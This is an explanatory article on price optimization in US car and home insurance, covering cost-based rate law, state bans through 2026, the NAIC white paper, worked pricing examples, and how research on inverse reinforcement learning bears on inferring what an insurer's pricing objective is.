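# How regulators detect a forbidden objective behind permitted ones: price optimization in US insurance

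## How US insurers set prices and what price optimization adds

Price optimization means using a model to choose prices that maximize a business measure, such as profit or the share of customers who renew, usually by predicting how customers will react to a price. Retailers and travel companies have done it for years. It is contentious in US car and home insurance because state laws tie prices to the expected cost of covering each customer.

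Two drivers of the same age, with the same clean record and the same car, might pay different prices even if they live in towns where the insurer expects identical costs. One might pay $750 a year and the other $828, because a model predicts that drivers in the second town will renew anyway. Insurance Journal (2015) used a case much like this one to explain a notice in which California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, told insurers that the practice violates the law. Neither price looks wrong by itself. The insurer may be phasing in an increase, or avoiding a price that limited data only weakly support, and regulators often accept such reasons. For more than a decade, regulators, journalists and litigants have looked for evidence that could show whether an insurer also aims to charge customers more because they are likely to stay.

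### The legal standard

Each US state regulates insurance through its own commissioner or department. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), writes model laws that legislatures can adopt. According to the NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), almost every state requires that rates for personal lines, the policies individuals buy for their cars and homes, not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. (Kentucky applies the rule only where the market is not competitive, and Illinois only to workers' compensation and medical liability cover.) An excessive rate is too high for the cover, and an inadequate one is too low to pay for it. Insurers may discriminate between customers, for example by charging a new driver more than an experienced one. Under two NAIC model laws, discrimination is unfair when "price differentials fail to reflect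 equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". The Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries in this field, similarly defines a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs.

States differ in when they review an insurer's prices. An insurer that wants new prices submits a rate filing, which contains the rates, the rules for applying them and the supporting analysis. In a prior-approval state, it must wait for the regulator's approval before using the new rates. In a file-and-use state, it can charge them once it has filed them, and the regulator may examine and disapprove them later, so customers can be charged an optimized price before anyone has reviewed it. Some states move an insurer from one system to the other. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Rating Practices* section, a commissioner who has disapproved a rate as unfairly discriminatory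 may order the insurer to submit its rates for approval.

### Building a premium

An insurer calculates a premium by multiplication. It starts from a base rate and, for each rating factor (a characteristic such as age, territory or type of car), multiplies by a number, the relativity, that belongs to the customer's category. With invented figures, and only three factors where a real rating plan has many, last year's premium for either of the two drivers was:

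$500 (base rate) × 1.20 (territory) × 1.50 (age) × 0.80 (clean record) = $720

That is the current price, the one in force before a new filing. Now the insurer's actuaries study newer claims and conclude that both towns need a territory relativity of 1.40, which would give a price of $840. This is the indicated price, the one that the insurer's own cost analysis supports, with expenses and a reasonable profit included. The insurer doesn't have to propose it. The indication is an estimate that may rest on few claims or miss recent changes, and a jump from $720 to $840 would annoy customers. The price the insurer does propose is the selected price. Here it selects relativities of 1.25 for the first town and 1.38 for the second, which produce the $750 and the $828. Both lie between the current and the indicated price, where regulators usually leave some room for judgment.

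### Predicting who will stay

To choose between 1.25 and 1.38 with a model, an insurer needs to know how customers respond to price. The standard measure is the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in purchases divided by the percentage rise in price that caused it. In *Beyond the Cost Model*, the actuaries Guven and McPhail illustrate it with an accountant who has 100 loyal clients and raises the fee for a tax return from $250 to $275. If five clients leave, elasticity is 0.5 and revenue rises by 4.5 percent. If ten leave, elasticity is 1 and revenue falls by 1 percent. The accountant also offers newcomers, who are more sensitive to price, a discounted fee of $220, and recovers the discount from the clients who will not leave. Cost-based rate laws bar insurers from setting prices this way.

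Insurers estimate price sensitivity with a retention model, which they fit to records of past renewal offers: who the customer was, how much the price changed, and whether the customer accepted. Guven and McPhail use logistic regression, which adds up a score from these inputs and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. In one of their worked examples, a 25-year-old facing a 9 percent increase has a score of 0.288, which corresponds to a 57 percent chance of accepting. Putting a 20 percent increase into the same equation, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the chance only to about 55 percent, so this customer is quite insensitive to price. The inputs in the example include age and rating area, which are both ordinary rating factors. An insurer that wants to charge more to people who rarely leave can therefore raise the relativity of an area where few people leave, without using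 a factor labelled "loyalty". The area then serves as a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one.

An optimizer combines such predictions with an objective, the quantity to maximize or minimize, and constraints, the limits the answer must satisfy. Suppose the insurer is considering only $750 and $828, and its retention model gives the renewal probabilities below. Its objective is expected premium income, which is the price times the probability of renewal.

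| | Chance of renewal at $750 | Expected premium at $750 | Chance of renewal at $828 | Expected premium at $828 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 90% | $675 | 78% | $646 |
| Second town | 92% | $690 | 90% | $745 |

The lower price brings in more from the first town and the higher price more from the second. The result depends on the objective, though. If each policy costs the insurer $740 in claims and other variable expenses, and the insurer maximizes that year's profit instead, $828 is the better price in both towns. If the average price also may not exceed $789, and each town has the same number of drivers, the most profitable choice is again $750 in the first town and $828 in the second. Real constraints are similar. An insurer might hold the overall rate level fixed, limit how far any premium can move at one renewal, or keep each selected price between the current price and the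 indicated one.

### Three forms of optimization, and the older practice of judgment

The NAIC took its classification of methods from Towers Watson, a consulting firm that sold optimization software. *Ratebook optimization* keeps the structure of a rating plan but changes its relativities, as in the two towns. Towers Watson's software searches for the sets of relativities that come closest to the insurer's objectives within its constraints. *Individual price optimization* replaces the fixed ratebook with a price computed for each policy from predicted cost and demand. The NAIC understood it to be more common among US retailers and among insurers abroad. *Hybrid optimization* keeps the cost-based plan and adds a factor derived from a demand model. That factor can reflect expected retention, profitability, or how fast a customer's premium moves from its old level to the new one, and it may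 be unrelated to expected cost.

Insurers defended the ratebook form in particular. The Casualty Actuarial Society told the NAIC that insurers using it do not charge different premiums to people with the same risk profile, because their rating plans contain no mechanism for doing so. This is correct under the NAIC's definition of a risk profile, which is the set of characteristics that the rating plan uses to calculate a premium. But the two drivers live in different towns, and town is one of those characteristics. The society's argument does not apply to them because they have different risk profiles, even though the insurer's own analysis assigns them the same cost.

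A broader defence was that insurers had always departed from indicated prices and that regulators had always let them. Robert Hartwig, then president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, made this argument to state legislators in July 2015, using newly licensed drivers as his example. Insurance Journal's *The Price of Price Optimization* (2015) reports him saying that these drivers would pay even more if companies charged them the full indicated price, and that regulators had never objected to this restraint. The example shows that departing from the indicated price is not in itself a violation, but it doesn't settle whether an insurer may set the size of the departure by what each group of customers will tolerate.

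Before price optimization, the NAIC acknowledges, insurers often considered how close they could come to the indicated premium without hurting retention. They relied largely on judgment and made these decisions for broad groups, such as an entire territory. With price optimization, an insurer measures customer demand and calculates how each departure from the cost-based rate affects profit or retention. It can also do this for many small classes at once and perhaps, the NAIC thought, eventually for single policyholders. The difference between judgment and optimization is therefore partly one of degree. It also matters to investigators, because an actuary's hunch about loyal customers may leave no record, while someone has to specify an optimizer's objective and constraints before it will run.

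### Early use and the states' response

The best-known figures on use come from a 2013 survey of 73 major insurers by Earnix, a software company that sells price optimization products. By the NAIC's account, 55 percent of the insurers considered customers' price elasticity. Among large insurers, those with gross written premiums above $1 billion, 45 percent used some form of price optimization, and a further 29 percent of all the companies planned to. Insurance Journal puts the share of all North American insurers then optimizing prices at 26 percent. Earnix had a commercial interest in wide adoption, and "some form" could range from light adjustment of a ratebook to individual pricing. Yet state regulators told the NAIC that they had received few filings that mentioned the practice. The NAIC suggested that insurers might not be disclosing it clearly, or might be using it in ways that were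 not directly part of a filed rating plan.

The NAIC began studying price optimization in late 2013. Maryland became the first state to declare it illegal on October 31, 2014, according to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026). Ohio and California followed in February 2015. New York sent insurers a list of questions that March, and Florida, Vermont and Washington acted between May and July. By the time Colorado issued its notice in November, Insurance Journal (2015) counted 15 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia. An NAIC task force adopted the white paper that same month, and the full membership adopted it in April 2016. Adriano, in *Yet another state moves to ban price optimization*, counted Missouri as the seventeenth state. These early actions were mostly bulletins and notices in which regulators interpreted existing rate laws.

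States took new action against price optimization in 2026. In early September, the Texas regulator issued a bulletin against the practice, one of five steps Governor Greg Abbott had ordered on August 24, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026). Abbott linked the move to the cost of home insurance. *Governor Abbott Reminds Insurers Of Price Optimization Ban Under Texas Law* (Lollar, 2026) quotes him as saying that cost had risen 79 percent in six years. Michigan went further and passed a statute. State senator Jeremy Moss introduced the bill in June, when twenty other states already outlawed the practice, according to Michigan Advance's *Moss introduces bill to ban ‘predatory’ price optimization by insurance companies* (2026). The House passed an amended version by 97 votes to 7, and Governor Gretchen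 Whitmer signed it on September 21, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98* (2026). The latest state to act is West Virginia, whose commissioner, Erin Hunter, issued a bulletin in October.

It is unclear how many insurers optimize prices today. Hunter wrote that some "may be using" the practice in West Virginia, but did not explain why she thought so when Rabb asked her (*Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, 2026). A spokesman for the Insurance Information Institute told Rabb that, according to its researchers, no US property and casualty insurer engages in it, and State Farm, one of the state's largest property insurers, denied doing so. Rabb's article contains no figures from either side. The denials also depend on what the speaker counts as price optimization. In 2015 Hartwig, speaking for the same institute, complained that states were using the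 term for pricing techniques that some regulators had approved for decades. An insurer that takes this view could consult a retention model when it selects its relativities and still say, in good faith, that it does not optimize prices.

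## What the state bans forbid

An insurer that consults a retention model may break the ban in one state and comply in another. The bans rest on the same rule, that rates must not be unfairly discriminatory, but regulators have described the forbidden practice differently. Florida defines it by the insurer's aim, and California by the information the insurer uses. Minnesota's commissioner objected that optimized prices lack a basis in expected cost. Maryland's regulator objected, among other things, to the result that customers who pose the same risk pay different prices. Proving an aim takes different evidence from proving a result, so the wording of a ban largely determines how regulators can enforce it.

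### Banning an aim or the use of information

Florida's insurance commissioner, Kevin McCarty, sent insurers a memorandum in May 2015. According to Insurance Journal's *Florida Bans Price Optimization; Insurers Question Definition* (2015), he defined price optimization as a process for modifying the premium that a customer or class would otherwise pay "in order to maximize insurer retention, profitability, written premium, market share" or some mix of them. He added that the process uses price elasticity of demand. Under this definition, an investigator has to show what the insurer was trying to maximize. The best evidence would be the optimizer's settings or the written reasons of the people who chose the prices.

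Alex Hageli of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, a trade group, complained that the definition was too vague. He feared that the memorandum might cover the common practice of phasing in a large but justified increase over several renewals, which insurers do partly to keep customers and sometimes because regulators ask them to. He also asked what "maximizing profit" meant, but agreed with regulators that the use of price elasticity was a concern. J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America, a former Texas insurance commissioner, welcomed the memorandum because he thought insurers should not vary premiums by how likely people are to shop around. Both men were talking about the use of predicted customer behaviour, although McCarty's definition is mainly about the insurer's purpose.

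Insurers can also easily supply a written purpose. In February 2015, the law firm Carlton Fields warned in *California Bans Use of Price Optimization* that litigants could use software vendors' advertisements to impute improper motives to insurers, and it advised insurers to document the legitimate business purposes of their adjustments. A memo written on that advice may be truthful, but it is weaker evidence of the insurer's aim than the objective someone entered into an optimizer.

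California's notice of February 18, 2015 applies the term to "any method of taking into account" that one individual or class is willing to pay more than others, as quoted in Locke Lord's *California Department Bans Price Optimization* (2015). This definition covers a manager's guess as well as a model, and the notice requires no finding about purpose. The word "class" extends the definition to a territory or an age group, and so to the two towns in the earlier example. To prove a violation, an investigator would trace how the insurer reached its selected relativities and look for an estimate of customers' reactions.

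Maryland's 2014 bulletin covers more kinds of information. Insurance Journal reports that, by the state regulator's description, an insurer optimizes prices when it lets rates depend on anything besides "the risk of loss", for example on how likely a customer is to renew. One developer of optimization models had indicated that it considers whether a policyholder has complained. Someone who complains is probably dissatisfied and may leave after an increase, so the insurer charges them less than an equally risky customer who hasn't complained. Under Maryland's bulletin, an investigator could make the case by finding complaint records among the model's inputs, even if the insurer never calculated an elasticity. According to Insurance Journal, Connecticut's commissioner, Katharine Wade, also barred insurers in December 2015 from basing rates on a customer's propensity to shop or complain. Her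 department warned that it might discipline insurers it later found to have used price optimization or concealed it.

Some states defined price optimization by both the insurer's purpose and the kind of information it used. In February 2015, Ohio's regulator defined it as varying premiums on factors unrelated to the risk of loss in order to charge "the highest price that the market will bear", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Ohio bans insurer use of price optimization* (2015). The regulator would therefore have to prove both that an insurer used such factors and that it did so for that purpose. The Indiana Department of Insurance's *Bulletin 219 Price Optimization* (2015) has a looser definition, which joins two descriptions with "and/or": using data to predict who will accept higher rates without leaving, and varying premiums on non-risk factors to charge the most the market will bear.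 Read literally, using such a prediction to set rates is enough to meet Indiana's definition.

### Requiring a basis in cost or an equal result

Minnesota's commerce commissioner, Mike Rothman, argued in a November 2015 bulletin that any use of price optimization in ratemaking is unfairly discriminatory because it is "not an actuarial estimate" of losses, expenses and risk (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer Groups Applaud Minnesota Commerce Commissioner for Banning Price Optimization*, 2015). According to the NAIC, Washington State treats price optimization as unlawful only to the extent that it produces premiums or rating factors unrelated to cost and risk.

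If the law requires prices to be based on cost, a reviewer can start without knowing the insurer's objective. The insurer presents its cost analysis, and the reviewer checks whether the selected price follows from it. Vermont's regulator allows insurers to use judgment in selecting the price, but not judgment based on a non-risk factor such as price elasticity, according to Insurance Journal's *Vermont Issues Bulletin on Price Optimization in Personal Lines Ratemaking* (2015). Insurers there must disclose in each personal lines filing whether they use such factors.

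A cost analysis usually supports a range of relativities, and an insurer can optimize within that range. A reviewer who checks only whether costs support the price will accept it. Carlton Fields' *Still No Consensus On Price Optimization In Calif* points out that the same price could be unlawful under California's definition if the insurer selected the relativity with an improper motive. The firm saw the same difficulty in an early court ruling in a lawsuit against Allstate, and found little guidance in either the definition or the ruling on how to tell improper motives from lawful ones.

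Several regulators also explained their bans by the unequal prices that the practice can cause. In Maryland, charging different premiums to two policyholders with like risk characteristics is a violation. Vermont's bulletin describes two policyholders with the same loss history and risk profile who receive different increases. An investigator can show this kind of difference from prices alone, once it is clear what makes two risks equal. If equal risks are those with the same risk profile in the NAIC's sense, the test is simple, but it can't detect optimization of the relativities themselves.

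Insurance Journal explained the California notice with an example of two consumers in different locations who have "the exact same risk profile". The example only makes sense if the phrase means the same expected cost. Testing whether customers match in this way would require a cost estimate for each one as well as the prices. British and Irish regulators have since made rules about the resulting prices, specifically what insurers may charge renewing customers.

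### Paragraph 48 of the NAIC white paper

The NAIC's task force decided in 2015 not to recommend a definition of price optimization. In paragraph 48 of its white paper it recommended instead that states disallow any practice that adjusts rates or premiums and "cannot be shown to be cost-based" or to comply with state rating law. It then listed four practices that it considered, at a minimum, inconsistent with the rule against unfair discrimination:

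- price elasticity of demand
- propensity to shop for insurance
- retention adjustment at an individual level
- a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

States do not have to follow the paper, though it includes a model bulletin with the same list.

The task force broadened the list on the day it was adopted, November 19. In the previous draft, the items on elasticity, shopping and retention applied only "at an individual or granular level", where "granular" meant that an insurer had sorted customers into classes too small for reliable statistics. The task force removed this qualifier from elasticity and shopping, and removed only the word "granular" from retention. It also rewrote the introduction, which would have prohibited adjustments based on the listed items, to call the items themselves practices. But elasticity is a measurement, and the final text doesn't specify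 whether it bars insurers from estimating elasticity, looking at it, or only using it to raise prices.

If each of the two towns has thousands of drivers, neither is a granular class. Because of that qualifier, the draft list would not have covered an insurer that raised the second town's relativity further because fewer people there would leave. The final list covers this practice.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2016) asked the NAIC to restore a limit that would confine the items on elasticity and shopping to analysis of individual policyholders' characteristics. States could still adopt stricter rules, since the list is only a minimum. The Academy argued that insurers normally decide how far to cap increases by looking at how customers responded to earlier ones, which is a consideration of elasticity, and that caps can be in the public interest, according to the white paper itself.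 In a letter of November 2015, the Academy had also raised a problem with the retention item. A rule that caps increases at 20%, or moves everyone 70% of the way from the old rate to the new, is uniform, but many insurers' systems apply it policy by policy, so it could count as a retention adjustment at an individual level.

The full NAIC membership adopted the paper without this change. The Academy was right that the text is inconsistent about caps, but its proposed change went well beyond caps. By the Academy's own description, the change would have let insurers use price elasticity for a class or territory to decide how far to depart from the indicated rate. The model bulletin addresses the problem more narrowly by expressly exempting capping and transitional pricing on a group basis.

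Consumer groups wanted the broad wording. The Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice told the task force that price optimization adds a systematic component to rates that has nothing to do with cost. They argued that insurers had selected rates below the indicated ones for decades without it, and that nobody had shown it makes rates more stable. They also argued that a cost-based standard does not permit unfair discrimination to avoid disruption, and that customers whose premiums rise sharply should see the true cost and shop around.

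The groups worried mainly about people with few alternatives, particularly low-income and minority customers. A ban on individual adjustments alone would do little for them if an insurer could still raise prices for a whole territory. Survey evidence on who shops for insurance is mixed. In a poll by the Insurance Information Institute, 68 percent of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, compared with 61 percent of those above $100,000. When the Insurance Research Council asked about the previous 12 months, 21 percent of households with incomes under $20,000 had shopped, compared with 26 percent of those at $100,000 or more. Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped and Hispanic respondents the least. None of these figures measures how many customers leave when their premium rises. The case for extending the ban to classes doesn't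 depend on which groups switch least, since the ban would protect any group that rarely switches.

### How many states have acted, and Michigan's statute

In February 2026 Insurance Journal counted at least 18 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had expressly banned price optimization. The Texas and West Virginia bulletins bring the total to at least 20 states by late 2026. The total may be as high as 23, because Senator Moss of Michigan counted 20 states other than Michigan in June. The number is uncertain partly because it is unclear what counts as a ban. The NAIC's 2015 list of state actions includes Virginia, but Insurance Journal's list from that December does not. In 2016 Carlton Fields counted 19 states with bulletins and noted that the more recent bulletins expressed concern without prohibiting any particular practice.

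Michigan's 2026 statute built on a March 2024 bulletin. In *DIFS Issues Bulletin to Lower Costs, Protect Michiganders from Discrimination* (2024), the Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services called price optimization a "profit-maximization strategy" and promised action against its use "in any form". The bulletin itself concerns insurers' use of factors unrelated to risk or expense to charge the most that a customer will tolerate. This practice "often, but not always" involves data analysis, according to ResourcePro's *Michigan Issues Bulletin Regarding the Practice of Price Optimization*. Insurers may still use judgment and data analytics that do not rest on willingness to pay, as the insurance editor Sugrim explains. Moss wanted to put the prohibition "permanently into our state law", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Michigan bill targets insurance price optimization*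 (2026).

The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to MichiganVotes, the Senate's version barred the use of price optimization "in any way". The Senate rejected an amendment from Senator Lana Theis to strike those words and limit the definition to rates that exceed what actuaries can justify. In August the House adopted similar changes from Representative Mike Harris, and the Senate accepted them by 32 votes to 2. The definition now applies only when an insurer charges on the basis of a customer's "price tolerance" and the resulting adjustments are "not actuarially justified". An insurer that measured price tolerance but kept its prices within a justified range therefore has a defence under the statute that the department's "in any form" wording did not offer. The law covers property and casualty insurers and took effect immediately (Santiago 2026, *Michigan bans price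 optimization in property and casualty ratemaking*).

Connecticut's legislature was considering a ban in February 2015, months before Wade issued the bulletin. In Illinois, Representative Jaime Andrade introduced a bill to ban the practice in the 2015–16 session, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5719*, which defined it much as Maryland did. Illinois had no rule on car and home rates for a bulletin to interpret, but it will have one from July 1, 2027, under laws described in the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*.

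### Hard cases

Suppose an insurer uses a retention model only to forecast expenses. It spends $120 to win each customer and spreads that over the years it expects the customer to stay. Someone likely to stay six years then pays $20 a year toward this cost, and someone likely to stay two years pays $60. Maryland's bulletin gives likelihood of renewal as an example of a forbidden factor, so a literal reading forbids this practice. Ohio's law, however, allows differences that have a probable effect on expenses, and Insurance Journal's February 2026 article also describes charging for differences in operating cost as proper. The loyal customer pays less in this example, whereas price optimization would usually make that customer pay more. An investigator who finds a retention model in an insurer's files therefore also has to learn how the insurer uses its output and whether that raises or lowers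 loyal customers' prices.

A cap that applies to everyone is harder to classify. A driver who now pays $720 would pay $840 under a new rating plan, but a 10 percent cap holds the renewal to $792. A new customer with the same characteristics pays the full $840. The NAIC accepts such differences for a time. But if the insurer chose 10 percent to maximize retention, because its retention model predicts that many customers would leave above that level, Florida's definition seems to cover the cap. California's probably doesn't, because it concerns willingness to pay "relative to other individuals or classes", and a single cap doesn't compare customers. Paragraph 48 lists elasticity without exception, while the NAIC's model bulletin exempts the cap.

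Suppose a manager sets prices without a model. The insurer's costs support a 20 percent discount for drivers with a clean record, but its rivals offer 10 percent, so the manager chooses 12. On a $900 premium, these drivers pay $792 instead of $720, and the insurer can use the difference to keep its other prices competitive. If the manager reasoned that these drivers wouldn't find a better deal elsewhere, the phrase "any method" in California's ban would cover that reasoning, and the lack of data analysis is no defence under Michigan's 2024 bulletin. Yet the NAIC acknowledges that regulators may let insurers reflect the competitive environment, depending on the situation, and all drivers with the same profile pay the same price. A violation would depend on the manager's reasoning, which may not be written down.

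An insurer could also optimize prices without estimating elasticity. Its pricing model might contain only age, territory, type of car and past claims. Each year the analysts keep the increases in territories where renewals stayed steady and reverse them where customers left. After several rounds, relativities are highest, compared with cost, in the territories where customers tend to stay. If the analysts want to maximize retained premium, they have the aim that Florida describes, though the insurer could point out that McCarty's definition also mentions elasticity. California's definition may apply as well, but an investigator could not prove it from a list of the model's inputs and would have to examine how the analysts chose between successive versions. In Vermont, the insurer could answer in good faith that it uses no non-risk factor such as price elasticity. A reviewer who compares prices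 with costs would notice the practice only after the relativities had moved further from the indicated ones than the insurer could explain.

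## Why prices alone may not reveal what an optimizer is maximizing

A reviewer who compares prices with costs can see that an insurer has departed from its indicated prices, but not necessarily why. Economic theory predicts that when an insurer maximizes profit without limits, customers who are less likely to leave pay more than others who cost the same to insure. Caps and similar limits can hide this pattern, and what remains may fit a lawful aim as well as a forbidden one.

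### Profit without limits

Suppose an insurer quotes a customer a renewal price p and expects to spend c on that customer's claims and expenses. It predicts that the customer will renew with probability r, which falls as p rises. Its expected profit from the customer is

r × (p − c)

and it chooses prices to make the sum over all customers as large as possible. Guven and McPhail call essentially the same expression a benefit function. They also extend it over time. For a new customer over three years, they multiply the chance of winning the customer by the chance of keeping them for two more years.

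Now suppose the insurer raises the price by one dollar. It collects the extra dollar if the customer renews, an expected gain of r. But the renewal probability falls by some amount s, and a lost customer would have brought in p − c, so the expected loss is s × (p − c). The insurer should keep raising the price until the gain and the loss are equal:

r = s × (p − c)

For small changes, the price elasticity of demand is s × p / r, so this condition is the same as

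(p − c) / p = 1 / elasticity

At the most profitable price, the markup as a share of the price is the inverse of the elasticity. For a customer who costs $850, that price is about $944 if elasticity there is 10, and $1,062.50 if it is 5. Where elasticity is below 1, a higher price always raises profit, so the insurer keeps raising the price until customers become more sensitive or it reaches a limit.

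Take two customers, A and B, who live in different towns. Each now pays $900 and has an indicated price of $1,000, of which $850 covers claims and variable expenses. The insurer's retention model predicts these renewal probabilities:

A: 0.95 − 0.0002 × (p − 900)

B: 0.95 − 0.002 × (p − 900)

Each extra dollar lowers B's renewal probability ten times as much as A's. Without price limits, the most profitable prices are $3,250 for A and $1,112.50 for B. A sensible insurer would not trust a linear estimate of renewal probability so far from the prices it has actually charged. But the two customers cost the same to insure, so the entire gap between their prices comes from the difference in their inertia.

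### How limits hide the pattern

Suppose two customers cost the same to insure, and each price must stay between the current $900 and the indicated $1,000. The NAIC listed this limit among those a state could impose, and recommended that states allow selections in that range if they are based on reasonable considerations that reflect loss and expense costs. Profit from each customer is still rising at $1,000, so the insurer charges both $1,000. An investigator who compares them finds equal prices for equal costs, even though the insurer used a retention model to maximize profit.

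If the insurer must also hold the two prices to a fixed total, the difference comes back in a weaker form. Suppose it takes only half of the overall increase that the indications support, so that the prices must total $1,900. Moving from $950 each to any other split is then revenue-neutral: it shifts premium between the customers but leaves the total the same. Every dollar the insurer adds to one price must come off the other, so it has to compare the two customers. Among customers whose prices are not at a limit, the net gain from an extra dollar, r − s × (p − c), must come out at the same number k, because otherwise the insurer could profit by moving a dollar from one to another. The markup is then

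p − c = (r − k) / s

An outside investigator doesn't know k, and the markup is negative if k is larger than r. The investigator can therefore no longer calculate a customer's elasticity from the markup. If a customer's price is at a limit, the equation does not hold, and the price shows at most that the insurer would have gained by moving the price past that limit.

The table compares three ways to split the $1,900.

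| Price for A | Price for B | Expected renewals | Expected premium | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $950 | $950 | 1.79 | $1,700.50 | $179 |
| $1,000 | $900 | 1.88 | $1,785 | $187 |
| $900 | $1,000 | 1.70 | $1,605 | $160 |

An insurer that wants to keep as many customers as possible charges A $1,000 and B $900. It can expect nine more renewals from every hundred such pairs than if it charged both $950. Both pairs of prices meet every stated limit. They also pass a test that compares customers with the same risk profile, because A and B live in different towns. The objective only affects which permitted prices the insurer chooses, but it results in A paying $100 more than B for the same expected cost. Allstate has defended its own optimization as a "tie breaker", which would also describe this example.

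The same prices also produce the most premium and the most profit, so an investigator who knew both renewal curves exactly still could not tell which of the three the insurer was maximizing. It may have been maximizing none of them. An actuary could also arrive at $1,000 and $900 through ordinary caution. If A's town has many claims on record and B's has few, the actuary might adopt the new indication in full for A's town and leave B's price alone until more data arrive.

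An insurer can often swap its objective and its constraint without changing its prices. According to Guven and McPhail, a company typically maximizes one measure while holding another at some level. They plot the best available combinations of demand and expected loss ratio (claims as a share of premium) as a curve called the efficient frontier. At a typical point on such a curve, the prices that keep the most customers for a given profit are also the most profitable prices for that number of customers. The insurer could truthfully say either that it maximizes retention while protecting its profit, or that it maximizes profit while protecting its retention. An investigator who asks only about the objective may therefore miss a retention target entered as a constraint.

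### One variable, two aims

The ambiguity is worse when one variable is a proxy for both cost and reluctance to switch, as years with the insurer can be. Suppose the expected cost of a new customer is $900 and falls by $10 for each year the customer stays. An insurer that charges exactly the expected cost gives a discount of $10 a year. A second insurer adds back $5 a year because long-standing customers rarely leave. Its customers see a discount of $5 a year, which looks like a reward for loyalty, but someone who has stayed ten years pays $850, which is $50 more than their expected cost.

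A third insurer, whose long-standing customers actually cost only $5 a year less to insure, would publish the same prices. Nobody could tell it apart from the second insurer from prices and tenure alone. An investigator needs claims data that show how cost changes with tenure. Farmers' tenure discount has raised this question in California.

Prices are more informative when cost and customer inertia would move them in opposite directions. Guven and McPhail describe an established group of customers whose costs support a 10 percent decrease and who are less price-sensitive than the rest. An optimizer that aims to increase overall demand would most likely raise their price. Caution about thin data might explain a decrease smaller than 10 percent, but not an increase. Guven and McPhail warn that a regulator could challenge such a rate and the insurer might have to revise it. An insurer that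 heeds this warning removes the most revealing prices from its filing before anyone else sees them.

### What researchers have proved about inferring objectives

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. The reward function scores outcomes, and the agent acts to maximize that score. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions that would make a given behavior optimal. Under each of them, the action the agent took in every situation is worth at least as much as any alternative. A great many reward functions usually meet this condition. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one that most clearly separates the observed behavior from the alternatives, but this choice is not evidence that the agent really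 has that reward function.

For A and B, the inequalities require that $1,000 and $900 score at least as well as every other permitted pair of prices. Renewals, premium and profit all meet this requirement, as does any weighted average of them, so there are infinitely many candidate objectives. A rule that scores every permitted pair equally also meets it, since an insurer with no preference could have picked these prices by chance.

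Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision in any environment. An insurer that counts its profit in cents has the same aim as one that counts in dollars. The ambiguity that matters arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no extra steps. Moving the walls distinguishes these possibilities. In one new layout, the agent's behavior shows that y is rewarding. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent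 prefers y.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can recover an agent's reward function as precisely as desired, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of outcomes until the best and the worst are known. Then, for every other outcome, the experimenter offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. The exception is that no experiment can rule out an agent that values every outcome equally, because such an agent may behave in any way.

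In a simulated maze of 100 squares, the largest reward was 10. Even the best of more than a thousand reward estimates, each based on observing a single layout, was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them: the observer sees everything relevant, the agent maximizes perfectly, the agent keeps the same goal in new environments, and the observer can design those environments. Pricing software comes closer than most agents to maximizing perfectly, since maximizing is its function. The people who use it are less predictable and may change its output before filing.

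For A and B, removing the $1,900 total is enough to distinguish the three objectives. The table shows the best prices with and without that total, with each price still limited to between $900 and $1,000.

| What the insurer maximizes | With the fixed total | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected renewals | A $1,000, B $900 | A $900, B $900 |
| Expected premium | A $1,000, B $900 | A $1,000, B $900 |
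| Expected profit | A $1,000, B $900 | A $1,000, B $1,000 |

Removing the fixed total does not distinguish caution from maximizing premium, because the cautious actuary, who follows the volume of claims data, would also charge $1,000 and $900. Swapping the two renewal curves would distinguish them. If a cheap rival opened in A's town and B's old alternatives closed, an insurer maximizing premium would reverse the two prices, while the actuary would leave them unchanged. Regulators can't rearrange a market to run this test, but large insurers file prices in many states over many years, under different limits and with different competitors. Each filing adds an observation, as long as the insurer's aim has stayed the same.

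More observations of the same situation help less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. One source is a change to the reward function called potential shaping. Suppose an insurer's internal score adds $200 for each customer who renews and subtracts the $200 it credited for the same customer a year earlier. Ignoring interest, these entries cancel over the life of the policy, except for a fixed amount that no pricing decision can change. The insurer would set the same prices without them, so finding the $200 bonus in the optimizer's objective would not prove that the insurer rewards retention.

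Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out candidate objectives that the other leaves open. Most of the kinds of data they studied leave similar candidates open when the environment is fixed, so they recommend collecting data from several environments. By the same reasoning, another thousand quotes from one rating plan would add little to an investigation, while a separate cost study or quotes from a state with different limits could add a lot.

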